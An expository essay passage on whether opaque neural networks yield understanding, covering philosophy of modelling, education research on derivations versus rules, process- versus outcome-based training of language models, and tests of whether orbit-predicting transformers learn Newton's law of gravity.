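In her reply to them, Sullivan gives an example that shows why the difference matters. Medical researchers trained a network to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It was highly accurate, and it classified patients who also had asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. The pattern was real, and more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But the researchers also wanted the network to help plan treatment, which required knowing how dangerous pneumonia would be to these patients without the usual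 care. A hospital that relied on the network might have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive.

Sullivan accepts the distinction but suspects that it does not change how opacity and understanding are related. The asthma case gives her some support. A doctor could find the problem by giving the network the same patient's details with and without asthma, and could explain it from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Neither step involves following the network's calculations, but the doctor would have to think of checking the effect of asthma.

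Shech and Tamir also distinguish details of a model that never matter, like the colour of ink on a map, from details that can matter to the phenomenon people are studying, like which stations on a subway map are connected. For Sullivan, whether a detail matters always depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language used for a model of segregation, for instance, is irrelevant to understanding segregation, but an engineer who wants to know why the program crashes may need to know it.

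Shech and Tamir disagree with Sullivan most about what a network helps people understand. Shech and Tamir propose that it helps people understand the relationships between features in the data, and they think it inappropriate to expect a network to explain why a feature predicts what it does. Sullivan objects that scientists use these relationships to understand something in the world. On her account, a network leads people towards an explanation, which further research has to support. She grants that the network does not supply evidence about causes. Since both sides agree on that, they differ mainly over how much credit the network should get for an explanation that other research establishes.

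### Toy models and phenomenological models

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that a network can represent a phenomenon even if its data and calculations look nothing like it. She points out that scientists already learn from models with this problem. Schelling's model, for example, is a toy model, meaning it is very simple and makes many false assumptions but still refers to something real. It assumes that moving costs nothing and that there is no institutional racism. Networks are not simple, but Sullivan argues that they work in the same way because they also depend on idealisations.

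The developers of the melanoma network, for example, shrank every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels. Shech and Tamir worry that such changes make the data less like real skin. Sullivan borrows her reply from the philosopher James Nguyen. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one does, but anyone who knows how to reverse the colours can learn the same things from it. On this account, we need a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the world. For Schelling's model, the key turns "the board always ends up segregated" into "a city whose residents have mild preferences of this kind is prone to segregation".

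Unlike inverting a photograph's colours, shrinking it loses detail that nobody can recover. If that detail matters for telling a melanoma from a mole, no key will help. Finding the key is also difficult. For the melanoma network, people would first have to work out which features of the image led to the classification, and then turn this into a claim about moles. Sullivan acknowledges that they may not know the right key, and that opacity may start to matter here. She proposes judging networks by whether their idealisations fail, but does not yet have an account of what counts as failure.

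The comparison also leaves out a difference in how people can interpret the two kinds of model. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes models whose parts people can interpret one at a time from models they can interpret only as a whole, and treats this as separate from how idealised a model is. Schelling's model is highly idealised, but each part stands for something, so a critic can drop the assumption that moving is free and see what changes. Van der Waals could likewise question a single assumption when he suspected that b was not constant. A network's users have no separate assumptions to check in this way.

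Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the comparison with toy models and argues that Sullivan overstates how much networks contribute to explanations. Jensen thinks a network is better seen as a phenomenological model, comparable to a law such as Balmer's formula. Such a model has an empirical basis from the start, but people lack knowledge of the causes behind the relationships it has found, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models. They argue that building a network depends very little on theories from the field that will use it. If so, a network's success is weak evidence about which of those theories is correct.

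Jensen's comparison suits most networks better than Sullivan's. Schelling had no evidence that his possible cause operated in real cities, but researchers knew what to look for. Balmer had excellent evidence for his formula but no cause to propose, and more measurements of hydrogen's lines would have made the formula more certain without explaining it. The melanoma network is in Balmer's position with respect to cancer. Both kinds of uncertainty can also apply to the same network. The one trained on dating photographs may have found a pattern that doesn't hold for other photographs, and even if the pattern did hold, nobody would know its cause.

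This dispute is partly about words, since Sullivan asks for evidence about the causes or dependencies at work in the phenomenon, and evidence about mechanisms would count. But Sullivan holds that the network helps to explain the phenomenon once that evidence is available. On Jensen's account, the network mainly describes a regularity, and people will understand why the regularity holds only when they find the mechanism.

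### What would connect the gas network to molecules

For the gas-predicting network, the obvious evidence is its accuracy on new flasks, preferably ones that other laboratories measured with other gauges. High accuracy would support its predictions of pressure, but this test could still miss a problem like the one with asthma. Suppose many of the training measurements came from cylinders with a safety valve that opens at 60 bar. The network would learn that the pressure stops rising at 60 bar, and new readings from similar cylinders would confirm it, even though the limit comes from the valves rather than the gases.

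Connecting the network to molecules takes a different test. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 2.5 litres at 300 K, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 9.98 bar, and an accurate network should give about 9.5 bar, which is 4.8% less. Multiplying 4.8% by 2.5 litres gives 0.12 litres per mole. In a fairly thin gas, this figure measures how far the attraction between pairs of molecules outweighs the effect of their size. Van der Waals's equation gives a/RT − b for it, or 0.10 litres per mole. Physicists can also calculate it from the force between two carbon dioxide molecules, which they can derive from quantum mechanics without measuring any pressures.

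If the network agreed with that calculation at many temperatures, its predictions would follow the pattern that molecular size and attraction should produce. The same test on nitrogen should give a figure close to zero at about 327 K, where the two effects cancel. Sullivan could reasonably count such agreement as a large reduction in link uncertainty. However, the 42-term formula for carbon dioxide could also pass the carbon dioxide test, even though none of its terms has to represent attraction. Passing the test would show that the network gives the right pressures for a gas of attracting molecules, but not that anything inside it corresponds to attraction.

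A chemist with this network would still understand something. Volume and temperature do affect the pressure, and she can change one in the network while keeping the other fixed. She can therefore say that the pressure in a sealed flask rose because someone heated it, and by how much. By Grimm's standard, under which the cook understands why her eyes are watering, the chemist understands why the pressure rose. But she could not learn from the network why heating raises the pressure, or why carbon dioxide's pressure falls further below the ideal than nitrogen's does. For that she would need the theory of molecules, which she already needed to interpret the 0.12.

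## Whether learning by derivation teaches more than learning by use

The chemist could get 0.12 litres per mole from the network, but she needed the theory of molecules to know what it meant. Similarly, teachers often see pupils who get the right answers but can't explain why they are right. Teachers have argued for decades about how much this matters, and some have run experiments to find out. AI developers now face a version of the question, because they can train a model on correct answers alone or on the steps that lead to them.

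### Rules with and without reasons

*Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) is the best-known statement of the problem in mathematics teaching. It distinguishes relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why, from instrumental understanding, which is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp describes a pupil who has missed a lesson and learns from the teacher that the area of a rectangle is its length times its breadth. He gets every exercise right and says he understands. Skemp once thought this was not understanding at all, but came to accept that it is what many pupils and teachers mean by the word.

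Such pupils get into trouble when a question doesn't quite fit the rule. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and they answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres.

Another boy had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the points, multiplying, and then giving the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had together. For 4.8 × 0.6, this gives 48 × 6 = 288, and then 2.88. He used the same method for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 and got 0.08, when the answer is 8. Ignoring the points makes each number ten times larger. In multiplication this makes the result a hundred times too large, so the point has to move back two places, but in division the two factors of ten cancel. A pupil who knew this would have seen that the method needed changing for division.

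Skemp also set out the case for rules without reasons, which are easier to learn, quickly give some success to pupils who badly need it, and often produce answers faster and more reliably. Even mathematicians who know the reasons often just apply the rule. He thought relational understanding was better in the long run because people can adapt it to new tasks and remember it more easily. For example, a pupil who sees how the areas of triangles, parallelograms and trapeziums relate to that of a rectangle doesn't have to remember four unconnected formulas. But most of his evidence came from classroom incidents, which can't show how common these failures are or whether different teaching would have prevented them.

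### What physics students think derivations are for

At the University of Maryland, 40 to 50% of engineering students who had just finished three semesters of physics agreed that all they learn from a derivation or proof of a formula is that the formula is valid and that they may use it in problems. The published study of the survey, *Student Expectations in Introductory Physics* by Redish, Saul and Steinberg, covers only the first term of physics, but at more places. About 1,500 students at six American colleges and universities took the survey at the start and end of the term. No more than 45% of students at any of the six disagreed with the statement either time. Among a group of experienced physics teachers, about 80% or more wanted their students to disagree.

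A term of physics had no consistent effect on these opinions. At a two-year college, the share who agreed fell from 48% to 41%. At Dickinson College, which replaced lectures with laboratory work and discussion, agreement and disagreement both rose as fewer students remained undecided. Redish and colleagues report a significant deterioration at a small liberal arts college, where disagreement fell from 36% to 25%, but the sample there was 12 students, so this is a change of about one person.

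Some students took "derivation" in the statement to mean "derivative". Such misreadings are probably not a large problem for the survey as a whole. When Omasits and Wagner asked students to explain some of their answers, more than 95% of the explanations matched the chosen option, although a few statements were ambiguous.

The students may also have been right about their own courses. Redish and colleagues describe an earlier study in which David Hammer followed two physics students at Berkeley. One tried to make sense of the subject for herself and struggled until she switched to memorising and matching patterns. The other approached physics much as beginners do, and did well. If exams reward choosing a formula and putting numbers into it, a student who thinks derivations only show which formulas are safe to use has judged the exams accurately. The survey is therefore better evidence of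 what students expect from derivations than of what a derivation could teach them.

### Reading an equation without deriving it

Kuo, Hull and colleagues (2013), in *How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems*, looked more closely at how individual students use a formula. They interviewed 13 students on a course for future engineers about the equation v = v₀ + at, which gives the speed v, after a time t, of an object with starting speed v₀ and constant acceleration a. They asked the students to imagine standing on a balcony, throwing one ball down at 2 metres per second and dropping another at the same moment. Gravity adds 10 metres per second to each ball's speed every second. The students had to say whether the difference between the balls' speeds after five seconds would be more than, less than or equal to 2 metres per second.

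A student the researchers call Alex used the equation to calculate the speeds of the two balls, got 52 and 50 metres per second, and subtracted. The interviewer asked whether someone could have answered without working out both speeds. Alex first thought so, but then decided that you would have to put in the numbers to be sure. Another student, Pat, noticed that both balls speed up at the same rate, so the difference has to stay at 2 metres per second. When the interviewer asked both students to explain the equation, Pat described an object that starts at some speed and gains or loses speed through acceleration, while Alex described a way to find the speed from the other three quantities.

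Alex knew something about where the equation came from. She said it was the integral of acceleration, which is how a calculus course derives it, but this did not lead her to the shortcut. Pat found the shortcut without deriving anything, by seeing what each part of the equation contributes to the motion. A good derivation can teach people to read an equation this way, as van der Waals's does for a and b, but Alex's case suggests that people can know where a formula comes from and still use it only to calculate.

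Of the other eleven students, three found a similar shortcut, seven did not, and one gave an unclear answer. Kuo and colleagues make no statistical claims from so few people. They also point out that Alex combined equations with physical reasoning later in the interview, so her answers about the two balls don't show that she was unable to do so.

*Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (2019) reports a larger test, with 324 physics students, of whether teachers can encourage this kind of reasoning. One group learned to connect calculations with concepts. Compared with students on a control course, they more often chose to calculate on a qualitative question and more often used physical reasoning on a numerical one. A second group with the same kind of teaching also used more physical reasoning on the numerical question, but calculated no more than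 the control group on the qualitative one. The approach seems teachable, though other differences between the courses might explain part of the result.

### Experiments on explaining and practising

Full derivations are hard to test in a short experiment, so researchers often study children and simpler ideas, such as the meaning of the equals sign. Many children read the sign as an instruction to add. Given 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8, they might write 15 in the gap instead of 7.

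Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, gave fourth- and fifth-graders a short lesson on either what it means for the two sides of an equation to be equal or a correct procedure for solving the problems. The children who learned the concept came up with a correct procedure themselves and used it on new kinds of problem. Those who learned the procedure adopted it but had only limited success applying it to new kinds of problem. The procedure group's understanding of the concept also improved, so learning to use a rule seems to have taught them some of the reasons for it.

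In a later experiment with 85 children aged 8 to 11, *Promoting Transfer* (Rittle-Johnson, 2006) compared those who explained solutions to themselves with those who did not. Some children were taught a procedure and others had to invent one. In both groups, the children who explained did better on new types of problem.

However, explaining takes time that children could spend on more problems. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, therefore randomly assigned 69 children to three groups, all of which learned the same procedure. The first group then solved six problems in about 6 minutes. The second solved the same six and, after each one, explained how another child might have got a right or a wrong answer and why it was right or wrong, which took about 14 minutes. The third solved twelve problems in about 12 minutes without explaining anything.

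The children who explained knew more afterwards than those who solved only six problems. Their advantage over those who solved twelve was small and appeared in only some parts of the tests. All the groups did equally poorly on the questions that needed the most conceptual thinking. Much of the apparent benefit of explaining in other experiments may therefore come from the extra time, although even a small advantage is worth having if it takes only two more minutes.

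Asking students to explain what they study can also hinder learning. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* pools studies in which students learn from written-out solutions. These examples help students learn, but they helped less when researchers also asked students to explain them. Perhaps a clear solution already shows students most of what explaining it would add.

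An experiment with university students comes closest to comparing a derivation with a ready-made formula. Hallinen, Sprague and colleagues (2021), in *Finding formulas*, used rows of identical shapes that share edges with their neighbours. If each shape has s sides and the row has n shapes, the number of sides around the outside of the row is:

(s − 2)n + 2

In the outline of a row of shapes, each shape contributes all its sides except the left and right ones, and the two ends of the row add 2, so six squares in a row have an outline of 14 sides. In the second of three experiments, some of the 153 students practised with the formula from the start. Others first tried to find a formula themselves, then received the correct one and practised with it.

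All the students then saw shapes in two rows, where the formula no longer holds. Two rows of four squares have an outline of 12 sides, but the formula gives 18. Among students who had worked from printed diagrams, 68% of those who began with the formula used it unchanged, compared with 21% of those who had searched first. Among students who had to draw the shapes from a description, the figures were 49% and 47%. Drawing reduced errors among students who began with the formula, perhaps because it made them notice the shared edges, but it increased errors among the searchers, who already had more to do.

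Hallinen and colleagues also asked the students why the formula subtracts 2 from s. Among those who began with the formula and had diagrams, 63% could explain the subtraction. Since 68% of the same group had misused the formula a few minutes earlier, at least three in ten had misused it and could then explain it. Some of them may have worked out the reason only when they saw the question. Still, knowing a reason doesn't guarantee that a person will think of it when a problem changes.

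The students who searched had also spent longer learning, about 30 minutes compared with 16. In the third experiment, Hallinen and colleagues gave everyone the same amount of time and showed the students who began with the formula how each part of it corresponded to the picture. These students did about as well as the searchers, or only slightly worse. So it seems that people can use a formula sensibly without discovering it, but they need to know what its parts stand for, which they can learn from a teacher as well as from their own attempts. On the use view, a student who can adapt the formula to two rows understands it equally well whichever way she learned it.

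### Recovering a lost idea

In his essay *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, suggests that people test their knowledge by asking whether they could regenerate it if it disappeared from their minds. The test becomes stricter as they imagine losing more. If Yudkowsky lost every proof of Pythagoras's theorem, he thinks he could find one again. If he lost the theorem too, he is less sure he would notice there was anything to prove. But if someone showed him a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 and told him the third side was calculable, he thinks he could work it out.

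His other example is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice can follow this routine perfectly without knowing why it works. But if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble, he won't know what to do.

The test works well for parts of van der Waals's equation. Someone who has forgotten whether it contains V − nb or V + nb can recover the sign by remembering that molecules take up room. But very few people could work out that b is four times the volume of the molecules, a result that surprised even van der Waals. The test would therefore be too demanding as a definition of understanding, which Strevens's example of the tides also suggests.

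People can also pass the test without knowing why something is true. Balmer could have recovered his formula the way he first found it, by looking for a pattern in hydrogen's wavelengths, and still not have known why hydrogen emits those wavelengths. An engineer who deletes a trained network can produce another by repeating the training, without knowing why it works. The test only shows whether people depend on someone else for an idea.

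Deriving everything has drawbacks too. In *Derive or memorize?*, a blog post, the mathematician John D. Cook agrees that most students memorise too much. Some learn Ohm's law, which relates voltage V, current I and resistance R, as three separate formulas: V = IR, I = V/R and R = V/I. A student who forgets whether I is V/R or R/V can work it out by knowing what the letters mean, since more resistance should give less current. But Cook got through his first university course in probability without memorising anything, and later realised that deriving each result afresh was slowing him down and keeping him from seeing larger patterns. He now recommends memorising a result after thoroughly understanding it, once deriving it has become a chore.

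This is a serious point against the idea that more derivation always means more understanding. The temperature at which the effects of molecular size and attraction cancel is a/Rb for every gas, which explains why hydrogen seemed so different from the others. A chemist who had to rebuild a and b from colliding molecules each time she used them would be less likely to notice this. Similarly, one of Cook's readers, while training for a programming contest, insisted on writing every standard component from scratch until this became the main thing holding him back.

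Learning to use a theory can even come before any explanation of it. *Learn the mathematical structure, not the conceptual structure* describes its author's experience with quantum mechanics. After reading many popular accounts at the end of high school, the author could talk about Schrödinger's cat but never felt that they understood the subject. That changed when they read the theory's mathematical rules, which represent the state of a system as an arrow and specify how the arrow moves and what happens to it in a measurement. A feeling of understanding is weak evidence of understanding, but the rules at least let a person work out what will happen in a new case, which talking about the cat does not. Because quantum mechanics takes these rules as its starting point, a beginner would not normally learn them from a derivation.

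### Training models on answers or on steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, much as students show their working. In outcome-based training, developers use only the final answer to train the model. In process-based training, they also use the steps, either by giving the model good solutions to imitate or by marking each step it writes as right or wrong.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used 7,118 school mathematics problems for training. For the process-based version, they trained a model to imitate solutions that people had written. For the outcome-based version, they showed the same model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. They then trained it on only the solutions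 that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

On new problems the two versions were almost equally accurate. The model trained on steps got 22.3% of answers wrong, and the model trained on answers got 23.5% wrong. Uesato and colleagues then asked people to check the reasoning behind a sample of right answers. The checkers found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on steps and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers. These figures are rough because the checkers often disagreed. If a fault counts only when two checkers marked it, the figures fall to 4.8% and 7.9%.

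In one of the problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. Its training had not penalised such sentences when the answer that followed was correct.

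Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to choose the best of the 96 solutions. This reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 12.4% for the model trained on answers and to about 4% for the model trained on steps. One version of the second model had learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. To the researchers' surprise, its judgements agreed with people's marks for the individual steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. When they trained the model trained on answers on the solutions that this version scored highest, instead of on those that ended in the right answer, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about which steps are right from a record of which answers are right. The researchers expected this to work less well outside mathematics,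 where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a result that people approve of.

Training on steps made no noticeable difference on an unfamiliar collection of mathematics questions, where all the models got between 60% and 70% wrong. In the experiments with children, by contrast, learning the reasons helped mainly with new kinds of problem. The models trained on steps did have one practical advantage. Skipping the 30% of questions on which a correct answer seemed least likely cut their error rate by a factor of five, compared with a factor of three for the model trained on answers.

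All these models are weak by current standards, and training on answers has since achieved far more than the 2022 results suggested. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed layout. It had no human-written solutions to imitate and received no marks for individual steps. Its score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found it hard to define a step and to check automatically whether it was right. R1-Zero's reasoning was often difficult to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek first trained another model, R1, on some readable examples.

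By late 2026 AI systems had proved long-standing open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer program can check line by line. Such a proof is itself a chain of steps, so checking the answer means checking every step. But the program checks only the finished proof, and the model may have found it in some other way. Uesato and colleagues similarly warned that written reasoning in general need not match the calculations inside the network, where most of the computation happens. The sentence about days in a day may have misworded a sound calculation. In 2026 researchers still can't take a model's written steps as a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

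The model trained on answers is only loosely comparable to Skemp's pupil with his rule, and the model trained on steps to a pupil who knows the reasons. A model that imitates human solutions is more like a student copying out derivations, which is possible without understanding them. A model trained on answers has to find steps that work, as Hallinen's students did when they searched for a formula. Models also get far more practice than the children in the experiment by McEldoon and colleagues, who solved six or twelve problems. Children can learn from trying to explain something even if their explanation is wrong, whereas a model that imitates wrong steps will tend to repeat them.

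The experiments with children are therefore poor evidence about how to train a model, and DeepSeek's success is no reason for schools to stop teaching derivations. Comparing children with models is more useful for deciding how to test them. The boy with the decimal points could have filled a page with correct multiplications, and a model can get the right number of masks even when one of its steps makes no sense. Someone who sees only right answers to familiar questions can't tell whether the reasoning is sound, and has to change the question to find out.

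## Whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity

Researchers can also test a network that predicts the positions of planets on other quantities that depend on gravity, such as the force on a planet. If the network has learned the law of gravity as well as the shapes of orbits, it should do well on these. Planetary motion suits this test because astronomers predicted it accurately for decades before anyone could explain it.

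### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found how its speed varies along the ellipse, and how the time it takes to go round depends on the ellipse's size. Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with his laws of motion, this implies that a planet's path is an ellipse, which Kepler had to take as a fact. It also answers questions that Kepler's laws can't, because they don't mention mass or force. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, for example, the Earth would move into a smaller ellipse that took it to a third of its present distance from the sun, and a year would last about 141 days. The same law covers moons, cannonballs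 and the small pulls of the planets on one another.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict planets' positions would get from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, which obeyed Newton's laws except that the planets did not attract each other. They recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. This gave them 20 billion tokens, the separate items that the network takes as input. The network was a transformer, the type behind large language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. They trained it to predict the next token.

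The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² measures the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

A network could get such a score by fitting ellipses or by calculating forces. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias by giving it a little data on a new task and seeing how it generalized. They wanted to know whether it had a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data. In Newton's theory, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Two systems in the same state will move identically, whatever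 their histories, so a network that works from the state should give the same output for both in any new task.

The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has several steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a randomly weighted sum of the positions and velocities.
2. Fine-tune the network on this quantity, which means training it a little further, with only 100 examples.
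3. Record what the fine-tuned copy predicts for a fixed set of other orbits.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat this with other invented quantities, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
6. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the network bases its predictions on the state, the pairs of orbits for which it makes similar predictions should be the same as the oracle's. The probe doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because there are many reasonable ways to predict the remaining cases from 100 examples.

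The network did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The test may seem unfair, because the state includes the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star and so can't be worked out from its positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends noticeably on both masses. This network still did badly, even though they also made the test easier by giving it two values of the invented quantity from each orbit and asking for the rest.

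### Five samples, five wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the original network to predict force. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points should have pointed toward the sun and grown stronger as the planet came closer, but they matched the true forces poorly.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression, a search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind each. The true law has F proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found these instead:

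| Sample | F is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle, so the test could be passed. But the oracle was given the masses and the distance, while the network had to work them out from a list of positions.

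The results show that the network had no single rule for force that fine-tuning could bring out. That doesn't mean it contains five laws of gravity, since symbolic regression returns an equation however bad the predictions are, and bad predictions can easily produce a different equation each time. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

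### Legal moves and whole boards

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, and their result also suggests what a network learns instead of the state. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The researchers trained several kinds of network on lists of moves but never gave them the board. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

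In Othello, the state is the board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The probe gives one score for how consistently the network treats identical boards and another for how well it distinguishes different ones. A perfect score is 1. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to base its outputs on the board.

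The transformer seems to have worked partly from the legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares. The incorrect board still frequently allowed the same moves as the real one, so the networks had learned enough about the board to do what their training rewarded.

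Other results are more favourable to the networks. The transformer trained on Othello could learn to tell which colour had more discs on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes earlier experiments in which Kenneth Li and colleagues worked out the contents of more than 98% of the squares from an Othello network's internal values. When they changed those values to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it. Othello networks can therefore represent the board fairly accurately and use that representation to choose moves. To pass the probe, a network must also rely on the board when it learns a new task from very few examples.

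### How the bins damaged the network's sense of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. The first problem they found was its use of 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of adjustable numbers, which are random at the start of training. Bin 3,500 is then no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

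The network had only partly learned the bins' positions. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers representing each bin that would give its true position. The best sum had an R² of about 0.86. When positions were calculated this way, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents a planet's distance from its star this poorly has little chance of learning the law.

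In smaller trials with simple waves, the shortfall from a perfect map, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the number of training tokens divides it by about 2.2. With 7,000 bins, extra data eventually brought little improvement.

The simplest fix is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network uses its own predictions to make further ones, small errors build up until the simulated planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Bins limit these errors by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network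 learned to predict accurately from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

### A long history gives Kepler, a short one gives Newton

The improved network still did not work like Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues searched its internal values for quantities that describe the ellipse, including its length and width, and for quantities that describe the gravitational force. The results depended on the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use for each prediction.

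| Context length | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the planet's past and continue the curve. Two positions are much less to fit a curve to, but in Newton's theory they are enough, because over a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

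The first two terms describe the planet moving in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. To use this rule, a network has to compute the acceleration, which means computing the force.

The network with the long context also predicted better many steps ahead, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the one that represented the force less well. This is a problem for the prediction view, at least when researchers test accuracy only on more orbits of the same kind. In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a network can have a good world model without Newton's laws, just as people can catch a ball without solving equations. But he adds that continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, which Newton's laws also cover.

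These results narrow the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues but do not refute it. Their network did fail to learn the law, and Liu and colleagues found a likely cause in that same network. Liu and colleagues also showed that a fairly ordinary transformer can learn to represent the force if its design favours recent positions, so the failure is not inevitable. But they made the problem easier by giving every sun in their simulations the same mass. The acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network could not learn how gravity depends on mass. They showed that researchers can read the force from the network's internal values, but they did not test whether the network would use it to learn a new task, which was the question Vafa and colleagues had asked.

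In a later paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did include such a test. They kept the 7,000 bins and a network of about the same size. In one version, they also trained the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits its star. This cut its average forecast error from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). They then fine-tuned several versions on 25 examples of the force from each orbit and scored the predicted directions, with 1 as perfect. The plain version scored 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal values should change over time, scored 0.54, which is still poor because the force always points straight at the star.

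Building more physics into the network helps more. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), researchers can recover Newton's law from a network whose design represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. But the designers of such a network have already supplied the idea of a force between two bodies, which Newton had to think of.

### What this says about current language models

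The orbit networks learned only from positions, whereas language models learn from text that includes many explanations of gravity. Language models can state Newton's law and derive Kepler's laws from it, so a better question is whether they use the law when nobody mentions it.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, and asked for the values at the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Across five simulated solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law.

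Anyone who thought of gravity could have solved the problem with a calculator. In the printed example, the number given for a planet 26.99 units from the sun is 0.0000291. Multiplying this by the square of the distance gives 0.0212, and the other printed number, multiplied by the square of its own distance, gives the same result. At the last position, 25.62 units from the sun, the answer should therefore be 0.0212/25.62², or 0.0000323. The inverse-square law was surely in the language models' training data, but they mostly did not apply it here, like the students who misused their formula and could then explain why it subtracted 2. Some of the errors may also have come from having to produce 450 numbers in one answer.

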